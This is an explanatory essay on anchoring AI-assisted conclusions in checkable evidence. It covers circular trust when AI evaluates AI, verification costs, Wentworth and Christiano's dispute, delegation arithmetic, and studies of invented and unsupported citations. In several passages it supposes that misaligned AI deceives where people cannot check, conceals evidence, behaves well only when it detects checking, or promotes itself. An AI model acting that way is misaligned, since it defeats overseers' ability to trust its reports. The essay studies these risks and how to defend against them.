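# Anchoring AI-assisted public conclusions in evidence that people can check

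## What is the circle, and how is checkable evidence supposed to break it?

People increasingly use AI systems to find out what is true. They ask chatbots factual questions, have research tools search the web and write reports with citations, and give AI systems collections of records too large for any staff to read. Marchal, Chan and colleagues observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, already curate the information people receive, often in place of a search engine. Researchers call the ways people and institutions form their beliefs "epistemics", and tools meant to improve them "AI for epistemics". These tools include forecasting systems, automated fact-checkers and programs that trace a claim to its source.

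Nobody has time to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts. Peer review and penalties for dishonesty give people some reason to trust these experts. There is less reason to trust an AI system, because it may be misaligned, meaning that it may pursue aims its developers and users did not intend, possibly while appearing to comply. The problem is worst when AI is used to investigate AI itself, since a misaligned system's opinion on whether AI systems can be trusted cannot settle the question. One proposed solution is to accept an AI's analysis only as far as it rests on evidence that people can check for themselves.

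### What such tools could do about AI risk

Much of the case for AI for epistemics comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that one family of tools could help against several existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or a comparably lasting catastrophe. Forecasting systems could warn of new technologies and their strategic consequences in time for people to prepare. If those systems had a strong track record, rival parties might also come to agree on what to expect. Automated fact-checkers, including systems that assess how truthful other AI systems are, could stop groups from trusting the wrong source and failing to cooperate as a result.

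Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to "unforced errors". On this view, very few powerful people want AI systems to seize control, but many underestimate the danger and may act on that mistake. The essay estimates that reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about takeover would more than halve the risk. Better epistemics might also restrain people with bad intentions. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a "high-honesty equilibrium", in which most public statements are honest and somebody usually investigates the suspicious ones. Manipulating others' beliefs is then a poor way to gain power, and people can more easily notice who is taking catastrophic risks.

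These arguments rest on plausibility, and the halving is one writer's personal estimate. The arguments also hold only if the tools are right and people have some reason to think so.

### How the circle arises

A forecasting tool can earn trust through its past forecasts. It is harder to establish that an AI system is trustworthy, because the evidence may come from that system or a closely related one. The reasoning is circular if it relies on an AI's judgement to show that the same AI, or one that shares its faults, is reliable.

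A plan can assume that AI is trustworthy without making this obvious. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* includes the hope that trustworthy AI advisers would recognise runaway AI self-improvement as dangerous, and that humanity could then coordinate around their advice. But the strategy suits someone already "relatively confident about the alignment of near-human-level AIs", and whether that confidence is justified is the question at issue.

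The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, raises the same difficulty about one of the system cards that the developer Anthropic publishes with its models to report on their capabilities and safety. Had the model been deceptive and misaligned, nostalgebraist asks, would the company's tests not have turned up much the same results? Probability theory makes the worry exact. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities that each gives to the evidence:

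odds after = odds before × P(reassuring answer if aligned) / P(reassuring answer if misaligned)

Suppose an aligned model would give a reassuring answer 99 per cent of the time and a misaligned one 95 per cent of the time. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that the model was aligned should be about 51 per cent confident after hearing that answer. The answer is nearly worthless as evidence, even if it is true. Whatever trust nostalgebraist has in Anthropic's judgement comes partly from using the released model, which is evidence from outside the card.

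Milder forms of the loop already occur. In a February 2026 system card, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was well aligned. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of that card, points to section 1.2.4.4, where Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 under time pressure to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged there that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern about a later model, whose AI evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Neither critique treats this as a sign of a bad model, and both credit Anthropic with candour.

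The practice is also spreading. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that leading companies already use AI to speed up AI research, often with new models they have not yet released.

### From one AI to a chain of them

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* extends the problem to AI systems that build other AI tools. As research and software development become more automated, AI systems will also do more of the work of building epistemic tools. This work requires ground truth, meaning some signal of which results are good. Coding agents are good partly because they have plentiful ground truth about what works. Forecasting tools also have it, since events show whether forecasts were right. Conceptual research largely lacks it, because people find it hard to tell an explanation that clarifies from one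 that only feels satisfying. Human judges can provide the signal, but their labour becomes disproportionately expensive once machines do most of the other work, so developers have a reason to let AI systems do the judging.

This starts a regress, because AI judgements shape the first tools and those tools help to build or test the next ones. Forethought asks how anyone could ensure that subtle errors in the first systems shrink rather than compound. To use invented numbers, if the first tool is wrong in 10 per cent of its answers and each later generation makes half as many errors as the one before, the fifth successor is wrong about 0.3 per cent of the time. If each generation instead makes 1.2 times as many, the fifth successor is wrong about 25 per cent of the time. The two cases may look alike to anyone who measures the errors with these same tools, because the tools share the errors.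 Forethought calls for theoretical and practical work on the problem but concedes that it has no clear picture of the solutions.

Two risks follow. The first is epistemic misalignment, in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without their noticing. Forethought explains it through Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it, so training that rewards answers people find helpful may end up producing persuasive answers instead of true ones. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the tool does not seek power. An AI system that does seek power could mislead people on purpose wherever they cannot check its answers.

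Trust lock-in can occur once people rely on a tool that does not deserve their trust. Wide use leads people to trust a tool, which brings it more users, and the tool may then recommend itself and disparage its rivals. Its builder might have a hidden agenda, though Forethought thinks it is perhaps more likely that a mediocre tool simply arrives early. According to a companion Forethought essay, this situation could persist because people with poor information struggle to recognise better information, and because the output of today's models becomes training data for future ones.

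Forethought worries less about epistemic misalignment in forecasting and most about it in conceptual research. For tools that track misinformation, it worries mainly about lock-in. Judgments about whether an AI system is trustworthy seem exposed to both risks, because no later event reliably reveals a well-hidden aim, and whichever tool people consult about trustworthiness gains influence over which tools they consult next. To prevent lock-in, Forethought recommends open tools with an audit trail that outsiders can inspect when they disagree about which tools deserve trust.

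### The argument for anchoring

With an audit trail of this kind, people may be able to use an AI without first deciding whether to trust it. In its 2024 essay, Forethought proposes that people could become more sceptical of unsupported AI statements but still believe those backed by an argument whose separate parts they have spot-checked. Goldhaber and Sourbut similarly argue in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* that "the epistemic power is in the process, not in the AI," and that checking, sometimes by an adversary, can limit the damage if a language model invents sources.

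The key idea is an anchor, which is a piece of evidence, attached to a claim, that a person can check without trusting the AI that supplied it. Here is the argument in steps, with the premise each step needs.

1. The AI may search in any way it likes. The premise is that evidence stands or falls by its own content, whatever process or motive led to its discovery.
2. The AI must return evidence for what it claims. This presupposes that suitable evidence exists, and that people can get hold of it by a route the AI does not control.
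3. People check the evidence. For this to work, checking must cost them much less than finding would have (the "verification asymmetry"), they must actually do it, and they must notice when the evidence fails to support the claim.
4. So trust in the conclusion need not rest on trust in the AI. This follows only if the checked evidence is enough to carry the conclusion. People must be able to judge the inference from the separate claims to the verdict, and nothing the AI left out may overturn it.

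The argument addresses nostalgebraist's worry by using a different kind of evidence. A misaligned AI can write a reassuring sentence as easily as an aligned AI can, but it cannot alter a page in an archive it does not control. So the ratio in the formula above, which was close to one for the AI's opinion, can be large for a checked page.

The four steps also do not show that the AI is aligned. A system with bad aims may provide good evidence, and people may use that evidence while remaining as suspicious of the system as before.

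Marchal and colleagues make a related but more demanding proposal. They want AI agents to supply a "justificatory audit trail" that sets out how an agent reached its conclusion, which tools it used, how it vetted its sources and under what conditions the conclusion would fail. The trail should be faithful to the agent's real reasoning, though they acknowledge that the written reasoning of current models is often a plausible story composed after the fact. Anchoring doesn't require this faithfulness, because step 1 leaves out the AI's reasoning. The drawback, in step 4, is that a person who doesn't know how the AI searched also doesn't know what it passed over.

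Some of these premises can be tested by experiment. Forethought suggests studies of AI-assisted forecasting in which a "red team", a group playing the adversary, makes the AI's advice as subtly misleading as it can. If the people taking the advice make terrible forecasts, one should assume that a scheming AI could fool them too.

### Three kinds of anchor

A primary document is the original record of a fact, such as a filing, dataset, transcript, log or paper, rather than a summary of it. The system card for Opus 4.6 is a primary document for what Anthropic disclosed about its evaluation. A reader who doubts the critique's account of section 1.2.4.4 can check it against the card.

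A reproducible computation is an analysis published with the data and code needed to run it again and get the same result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI model receives a paper's data and code and must rerun the analysis to check whether it produces the published results. AI systems succeeded roughly 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. The data and code anchor the paper's result because a person can run the analysis too. If an AI only reports that it reran the code and found a match, people need evidence they can check for that claim as well.

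A verifiable artifact is an object whose correctness people can test directly, such as a formal proof, a counterexample, or a program with tests. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five positive fifth powers. The equation 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ is a counterexample. Anyone with a calculator can confirm it without needing an opinion about the person or machine that found it.

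### A hypothetical case

Suppose that a public body is investigating an AI developer and wants to know whether the developer's model concealed errors from its users. It holds 10,000 pages of records and asks an AI system to read them. The system returns a report with 400 cited claims.

Without the citations, the body would be back in the circle, because the AI that read the records may share the faults of the model under investigation, and a misaligned AI could write a report as fluent as an honest one. The citations let officials check the report against the records. If every claim cites one page, they need to read at most 400 pages, or 4 per cent of the records. Some claims may need other kinds of evidence. A figure for how often users received a false answer could come with the data and the script that produced it, and a claim that the model hides a certain fault could come with a test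 that officials can run on the model themselves.

Unlike a member of the public searching the web, the body holds the records, so the AI cannot insert a page of its own. Marchal and colleagues warn of a "verification crisis" in which AI agents fill the information environment with material that appears to come from several independent sources, until the usual checks on a source's authority stop working. Step 2 of the argument would then fail, because people could reach the evidence and still not know who had made it. Even if the records are secure, checking the 400 citations leaves at least 9,600 pages unopened, and somebody still has to judge whether the cited facts amount to concealment.

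### Provenance tracing

Forethought's design for "provenance tracing" is the closest to a worked-out version of the proposal. A person who sees a claim in a news article, a paper or an AI's answer could look up the full chain of citations behind it, the original data, the assumptions behind the method and a reliability score for each link in the chain. They could trace the claim back through a tree of sources or read a one-screen "trust digest" explaining why it seems reliable or contested.

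Software would first break documents into atomic claims, each small enough to assess alone, and tag them by context, as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It would then build a tree by following each claim's citations and the citations inside those sources, and would estimate the probability of unstated connections. A scoring algorithm would assess the sources at every level, look for circular citations and for groups that cite one another to look credible, and adjust for conflicts of interest. Public databases would store the assessments with their past versions, and people could endorse or object to any single link. An AI answer without sources would count as a weak source, which would give developers a reason to build systems whose output people can audit.

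Applied to the public body's report, the design would produce a set of links from the 400 claims to the pages and a set of scores. The links are anchors, since an official can follow each one and read the page. Each score rests on an AI's judgement of quality, so the circle returns for anyone who reads the score and skips the page. Forethought recognises part of this difficulty. It regards citations and provenance as largely objective and credibility as partly subjective, and it warns that language models repeatedly applied to one another's output may accumulate errors.

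Goldhaber and Sourbut handle the scores differently in a closely related plan, which they call a "full epistemic stack". Its shared foundation would record where claims came from, what supports them and what people have said against them. Judgements of trust would come later, in whatever application a person chooses, so two readers who disagree about a source's credibility could still work from the same record of what it was cited for. Goldhaber and Sourbut concede that most people usually will not trace a claim to its origin. They rely instead on everyone knowing that claims can be traced, and on AI assistants, which they call "far less lazy", to do the tracing. AI would then be doing part of step 3 again.

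Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to building its system today. It has doubts about the cost of full coverage, and it thinks starting would be hard because the design has many interlocking parts and makes most sense at scale, so early builders would learn little from early users. It suggests beginning with pieces that are useful alone, such as a program that splits documents into claims, or an existing collection of papers re-indexed to show what each claim rests on.

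## When is checking an answer cheaper than finding it?

Mathematicians failed for nearly two centuries to find the counterexample to Euler's conjecture, but it takes only a minute to check. The conclusions in a report are usually harder to check. Computer science has an exact theory of the difference in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it, but the theory covers fewer cases than people often suppose.

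### Certificates and the class NP

Computer scientists sort problems by how quickly the work grows as the input gets larger. P and NP are two classes of yes-or-no questions. A question belongs to P if a computer can answer it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. It belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a piece of data that lets a computer confirm the answer in polynomial time. It doesn't matter how hard the certificate was to find, or who found it.

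One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. A network of 100 points has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible colourings, and every known method for deciding the question can take exponentially longer as networks grow. But a proposed colouring is a certificate that can be checked by comparing the colours at the two ends of each link, which takes 250 comparisons for a network with 250 links.

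*Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, lists other examples. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. Students can test a solution to a differential equation by substituting it into the equation, even if they cannot justify the trick that produced it. For some optimisation problems, a powerful computer can find the best solution along with a certificate that a phone could check.

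The P versus NP problem is whether computers can quickly solve every question whose answers they can quickly check. Most researchers believe they cannot, though nobody has proved it. People often generalize from this to the claim that verification is easier than generation.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes that inference in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. NP contains only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so the conjecture compares checking with finding only where checking is already easy. Polynomial time also describes how a computer's work grows with the size of the input, so it puts no limit on the hours a person needs to read a particular report.

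Most of the questions people want a report to answer are not problems in the technical sense used in complexity theory. In the comments on a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth gives the example of choosing the fridge that is best for him according to his own long-term values. He has no idea how to write a formal test that only the best fridge would pass. Another reader replies that complexity theory is then largely irrelevant, since the obstacle isn't a shortage of computing power. A hard counting problem can at least be solved eventually by a slow method, whereas nobody can describe any method for choosing the fridge. The public body investigating an AI developer similarly has no formal test for whether a model "concealed" errors, so a proof that P differs from NP would not tell officials how long an answer takes to check.

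### Tasks that are easier, equal or harder to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei takes a less formal approach in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, sorting tasks into three groups by comparing the effort of checking with the effort of solving.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku takes many attempts to solve, but anyone can quickly confirm a finished grid. Engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, and Wei says that any layperson can soon see whether it works. That is true of loading photographs, but less so of keeping passwords safe. His example closest to research is BrowseComp, a set of test questions whose answers are hard to find online. Solving one may require browsing hundreds of websites, but someone with a proposed answer can search directly to see whether it meets the question's conditions.

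*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean test of the same type, gives some idea of how hard it is to find answers. Its designers divided 60 questions among four native Korean speakers, who had up to 30 minutes for each and could use search engines but no AI assistants. Accuracy was low on the 30 questions from the verified part of the test. The designers did not time people who already had the evidence in front of them, so the experiment measures finding but not checking.

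Other tasks take about as long to check as to do. To check the sum of two 900-digit numbers, a person more or less has to add them again. Following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one.

Wei's remaining group contains tasks that are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. He cites Brandolini's law, a saying that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. Someone can propose in a moment that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but establishing whether that diet is healthy takes years. An AI report without sources belongs in this group, because the AI writes it in minutes and the reader may have to do a separate search to check each sentence.

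Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to mark answers in a mathematics competition, and a good set of test cases spares people from reading a program line by line. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. For example, if the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones settles many answers but not all. Citations similarly narrow a report reader's task from deciding whether a sentence is true to deciding whether the cited page supports it. But the preparation has to come from somewhere other than the AI being checked, or the check becomes circular again.

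Wei derives "verifier's law" from this asymmetry, which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Verification is easiest when people agree on what counts as a good answer and can check many answers quickly, with little noise and preferably with a score for each. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI systems have solved most of them so far. He also notes that a benchmark without most of these properties would be unlikely to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because few people have measured progress on the tasks left out. If the law is right, AI systems will improve fastest on tasks where people least need to trust them, and more slowly on questions like the public body's.

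### Explanations that let people check

An AI can add a lot of material to an answer without making it any easier to check. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Their main example is an AI that determines whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. If it outputs only a yes or no, a person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If it also draws the path, the person can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The person then has to solve only the mazes the AI got wrong, so together they can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

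Fok and Weld looked for this result in published experiments and tabulated 29 cases. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the human and AI together outperformed either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification. There was no such gain in 21 of these, and in the remaining three the gain also appeared when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five cases in which people could verify the answer, and Fok and Weld themselves classified the explanations after the results were public.

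Most of the unhelpful explanations showed which features had influenced the AI. These may help explain how the AI reasons, but they don't establish that its answer is right. An explanation's form matters less than the question being answered. If an AI answers "Ulm" when asked where Albert Einstein was born, and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, a reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, a reader who checks only that sentence could accept a wrong answer, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. A report's citations can fail in the same way if each cited page supports the sentence that cites it but the verdict depends on the records as a whole.

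Even in the maze, checking a path can show that a route exists but not that there is none. If the AI's path runs through a wall, another path may still work. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI must say which exit has the shortest route from the start. They expect that drawing a route to the recommended exit would help very little, but that drawing the shortest route to each of the three would help. The second expectation seems too optimistic if the AI is untrustworthy, because a person can confirm that the three routes are open and compare their lengths, but cannot tell from the drawing whether the AI has left out a shorter one.

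### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

Wentworth and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagree about how often real work resembles the maze. They are arguing about whether people could safely delegate AI safety research to AI systems, but much of what they say applies to any delegated work.

Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives an example from computing in which checking an answer is harder than finding one. A program "halts" if it eventually stops running. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

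Christiano replies that people's intuitions come more from ordinary experience than from complexity theory. Reviewing papers is easier than writing them, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. He thinks the halting example relies on borderline cases. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall, a 12-inch pile obviously qualifies, but checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches requires precise instruments and a definition of "tall". The person who ordered the pile can ask for a taller one instead. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts may receive one that stops only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. They can then ask for a program that more obviously halts.

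This works for evidence that looks doubtful. Wentworth answers that an adversary would look for cases that fool both the checker and the person who commissioned the work, and nobody sends back work that appears fine. The checker must therefore cope with every input the adversary might choose. He adds that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, he says, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replies that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. For delegation, he says, a meaningful probability of catching fraud is enough. He thinks most of the remaining difficulty arises because the attacker can choose one hiding place while the defender has to watch them all, and he expects AI systems to help by pointing out flaws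 that people can confirm.

Another reader of the post objects that Wentworth's example leaves out the supplier's duty to provide supporting evidence. If the supplier must send a proof along with the program, the person can reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow. This is close to the rule behind anchoring. The same discussion gives the example of a semiprime, which is the product of two primes. Anyone can make a large one by multiplying, but someone who sees only the product may be unable to tell that it is a semiprime. If the maker also hands over the two factors, the check is easy.

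In the 2024 essay, Wentworth traces his disagreement with Christiano to a difference in how they see the world. He believes that most of the goods in his house are worse than they could be, in ways he didn't know to look for when he bought them, so manufacturers have little reason to improve them. One commenter replies that this shows only that verification is not easy, whereas the claim was that it is *easier than generation*. A buyer who overlooks a fridge's faults would be unlikely to build a better fridge. Christiano did not join that discussion, and several commenters doubt that the essay describes his view correctly.

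Whether an answer is easier to check than to find matters for anchoring, and so does how hard it is to check. People save time by delegating when checking is easier, and Christiano's everyday examples suggest that it often is. But if the AI may be hostile, people also need to know how likely they are to notice a false answer, and an answer can be easier to check than to find and still be too hard to check reliably. Wentworth argues that if an AI system is safe only when it has some property that people cannot verify, verifying its other properties doesn't remove the danger. His first candidate for such a property is the absence of strategic deception. Refusing unclear evidence also means rejecting true conclusions that have no simple evidence behind them, along with false ones.

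### Proving that something happened, and that it never did

The dispute depends partly on the difference between existential and universal claims. An existential claim is that at least one thing of some kind exists or happened, such as "An engineer warned the company that the model was hiding errors." One authentic memo proves this, whatever the other 9,999 pages contain. A universal claim is that something is true in every case or absent everywhere, such as "No engineer ever warned the company." Every page without a warning is consistent with this claim, but a warning on the last page would disprove it.

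To establish the universal claim from documents, officials would have to read all 10,000 pages and have reason to think the collection was complete. Reading only the 400 pages the AI cited would show very little, because an AI trying to hide the memo would cite other pages. Checking therefore takes as much work as finding the answer when the claim is of a kind likely to appear in a reassuring report, such as that nobody raised concerns or that the model never misled a user.

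In complexity theory, the class NP guarantees short certificates only for "yes" answers. A valid three-colouring of a network proves that one exists, but nobody knows of a type of short certificate that would prove, for every network without a three-colouring, that none exists. Questions whose "no" answers have short certificates belong to another class, co-NP. One of Wentworth's readers suggests that asking whether an AI's plan is free of hidden messages is more like a co-NP question, since having the plan doesn't make it easy to confirm that nothing is hidden in it.

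A single counterexample is nevertheless enough to refute a universal claim. One equation disproved Euler's conjecture, and one log of a model deceiving a user disproves the claim that the model never deceives users. An AI that people do not trust can therefore be useful for finding counterexamples, even though its failure to find any does not prove a universal claim.

A short mathematical argument can also prove some universal claims. Suppose someone removes two opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining squares. The two corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement works. A reader can check that argument without trying any arrangements. Historical records seldom have a structure that rules out so many cases at once. The nearest equivalent is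 a record that a reliable process always makes, such as a server log of every change to a model. The absence of an entry is then good evidence that no change took place, but only as good as the evidence that the log is complete.

### When delegating saves time

For claims that people can check, simple arithmetic shows whether the exercise is worthwhile. Let F be the time a person needs to find the answer alone, V the time to check the AI's answer and p the chance that the AI's answer is right. The person always spends V on checking. With probability 1 − p the answer turns out to be wrong, and the person then spends F finding the right one. The expected time is

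V + (1 − p)F

and this is less than F whenever V is less than pF. The table applies the formula to three invented cases, each with a 70 per cent chance that the AI is right.

| Task | F (hours) | V (hours) | Break-even V (hours) | Expected time with AI (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer with one short proof of it | 40 | 2 | 28 | 14 |
| A report with 400 claims, 12 minutes to check each | 40 | 80 | 28 | 92 |
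| The same report, drawn from 10,000 pages that take 2 minutes each to read | 333 | 80 | 233 | 180 |

In the first case, delegation saves 26 hours. In the second, it loses time, and would do so even if the AI were always right, because checking alone takes twice as long as doing the work. To break even, people would have to check each claim in 4.2 minutes, or the report would have to make no more than 140 claims. People could also check only some of the claims, but they would then be less certain of the conclusions. The third case requires the same 80 hours of checking as the second but saves time, since a person working alone would have had to read everything. Checking a long report can therefore be worthwhile if the report replaces a very large search, but it is a waste of effort if the report elaborates on something a person could have looked up.

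*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on work from 44 occupations, applies almost the same formula to real tasks. On a subset of 220 tasks, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. Reviewing took about 27 per cent as long, so trying the AI first saves time only if its work is good enough more than about 27 per cent of the time. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to a professional's only 12.5 per cent of the time. A professional who tried GPT-4o once and redid the failures would have worked at 0.87 times the normal speed. GPT-5's work won 39 per cent of the comparisons, which would have raised the speed to 1.12 times normal.

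Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and better ones would win more often, but even faster or more accurate models cannot remove the time spent on review. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates from the same figures that if a person reviews everything, GPT-5 could speed up the work by a factor of at most about 3.6, even if every answer were acceptable. The estimates are also rough, because they rely on professionals' reports of their own working times and count every losing answer as a failure, although many were usable.

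The formula depends on several assumptions. One is that instructing the AI takes negligible time, although Patwardhan and colleagues do add the time the model takes. Another is that a wrong answer leaves nothing worth keeping, whereas in practice the person may reuse half of the evidence. The others are that the person would get the answer right alone, that somebody knows p, and, most doubtfully, that the checker always recognises a wrong answer.

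### When the checker misses errors

In the earlier example, a task takes 40 hours to do alone and 2 hours to check. If 70 out of 100 answers are right, and the checker accepts every right answer but misses 20 per cent of the wrong ones, it accepts 70 right answers and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. So 6 in 76, or about 8 per cent, of the accepted answers are wrong.

The expected time falls from 14 hours to 11.6 because the person redoes only 24 answers in every 100 instead of 30. A worse checker looks more productive to anyone who measures only hours. If a hostile AI disguised its errors so well that the checker missed 80 per cent of them, the expected time would drop to 4.4 hours, but about a quarter of the accepted answers would be wrong.

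Lijo suggests dealing with this by working out how long an error must take to fix before the tool stops saving time overall. In the example, delegation saves 28.4 hours per task compared with working alone and lets through 0.06 errors per task. Dividing the hours saved by the number of errors gives about 473 hours per error, so delegation is worthwhile if a missed error takes less time than that to fix. A wrong date in an internal memo would easily meet that condition, but an official finding that a deceptive AI system is honest might not.

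Lijo also models how long a sensible person would go on checking. Let κ be the average time needed to find an error that is there. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then 1 − e^(−V/κ), so the first minutes of checking achieve the most. If a missed error costs c minutes later and a detected one costs R minutes to repair, it pays to continue until the chance that an error remains undetected has fallen to

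κ / (c − R)

With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the share of errors let through is about 0.85 per cent. The AI's own error rate does not appear in the expression, so a person using a better AI would check for less time and let through the same share of errors, until the AI became so accurate that checking was no longer worthwhile. If anchors made errors quicker to find and halved κ, the share let through would also halve. The model gives a reason to prefer checkable answers over merely more accurate ones, though the exact result depends on the assumed curve, and Lijo has not tested this prediction on people.

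The person checking an answer may not be the one harmed by a missed error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate and how hard to check, and an employer who bears separate losses when the work fails. In the model, a slight difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can move them from careful checking to none. Workers who are poor at checking may rationally delegate too much, even if they are not lazy and do not overtrust the AI, and their work may become worse than it was without AI. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that an official with a deadline may check less than the public would want.

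The amount of checking also depends on p, which people have to estimate, so their trust in the AI can still affect how much they check. Lijo tested how the estimate affected an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI-written briefs containing nine financial figures each against company filings. In one experiment, 30 per cent of the briefs contained an error. When the reviewer had the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When its instructions put the rate at 3 per cent, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The test covered only 40 briefs and one AI model, so it isn't direct evidence about people.

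People could estimate p for themselves by checking many answers. By Lijo's calculation, they would need to see 352 answers in a row without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the AI's error rate was below 0.85 per cent. This bound applies to later answers only if they resemble the audited ones, and a misaligned AI might answer accurately only while it detected that people were checking.

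## Do the sources that AI systems cite support what they say?

A citation in an AI's report can fail in several ways, and some take much longer to discover than others. The source may not exist, which a reader learns by following the link. It may be about a different topic, which a quick look usually reveals. It may be on the topic but not contain what the AI attributes to it, so the reader has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Or the source may contain the claim, but the claim may be false. To discover that, the reader has to examine the source's evidence or look for independent evidence, which can take as long as answering the question without AI.

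Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, give an example of a citation to a real, relevant source that doesn't fully support the claim. It comes from a deep research agent, an AI system that searches many sources by itself and writes a report with citations. The agent wrote that the US branch of the accountancy firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, or roughly 0.5 per cent of annual fee income, and cited PwC's press release. The press release confirms the $1 billion but doesn't give the percentage. The agent had taken that figure, which may be right, from a LinkedIn post and another PwC article but cited neither, so readers can't check it using the citation.

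### Invented and dead links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested only whether cited sources exist. They took about 23,000 web addresses from the answers of ten AI systems and had a program request each one. If an address didn't work, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they classed the address as a real page that had gone offline. Otherwise, they classed it as invented.

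Depending on the system, 5.4 to 18.5 per cent of the addresses were dead, and 3.0 to 13.3 per cent were apparently invented. The estimates of invention could be too high, because the method counts a real page as invented if it went offline before the archive saved it. Rao and colleagues nevertheless call these estimates a lower bound.

The two deep research agents invented 10.7 per cent of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8 per cent for models that ran a simpler search. Google's agent accounts for the whole gap, since it invented 13.3 per cent and OpenAI's only 3.5 per cent. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were to real pages that had since disappeared. Links in citations written by people also stop working. Rao and colleagues mention a 2014 study in which more than 70 per cent of the links in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer worked.

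Invented web addresses are fairly easy to remove. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program that tests links, and let three models use it to correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not tell whether another 10 to 20 per cent of links worked, because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. The test does not rely on an AI's judgement, so people can repeat it without trusting one. Invented references have already caused trouble in courts and journals, and an author who could have run such a program has little excuse for including them in a report. However, the experiment did not test whether the working links supported the sentences that cited them.

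### From working links to supported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested together whether cited pages existed, were on topic and supported the claims citing them. They gave 14 AI models a web search tool and had them write cited reports. A program that used no AI split the reports into sentences and matched each sentence to its citations. The system then fetched the cited pages, and an AI judge decided whether each page was on the sentence's topic and whether it supported its facts, numbers and dates. A claim counted as unsupported if the page contradicted or omitted a fact, or left it uncertain.

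The table shows the results for six of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Model | Working links (%) | On topic (%) | Claim supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

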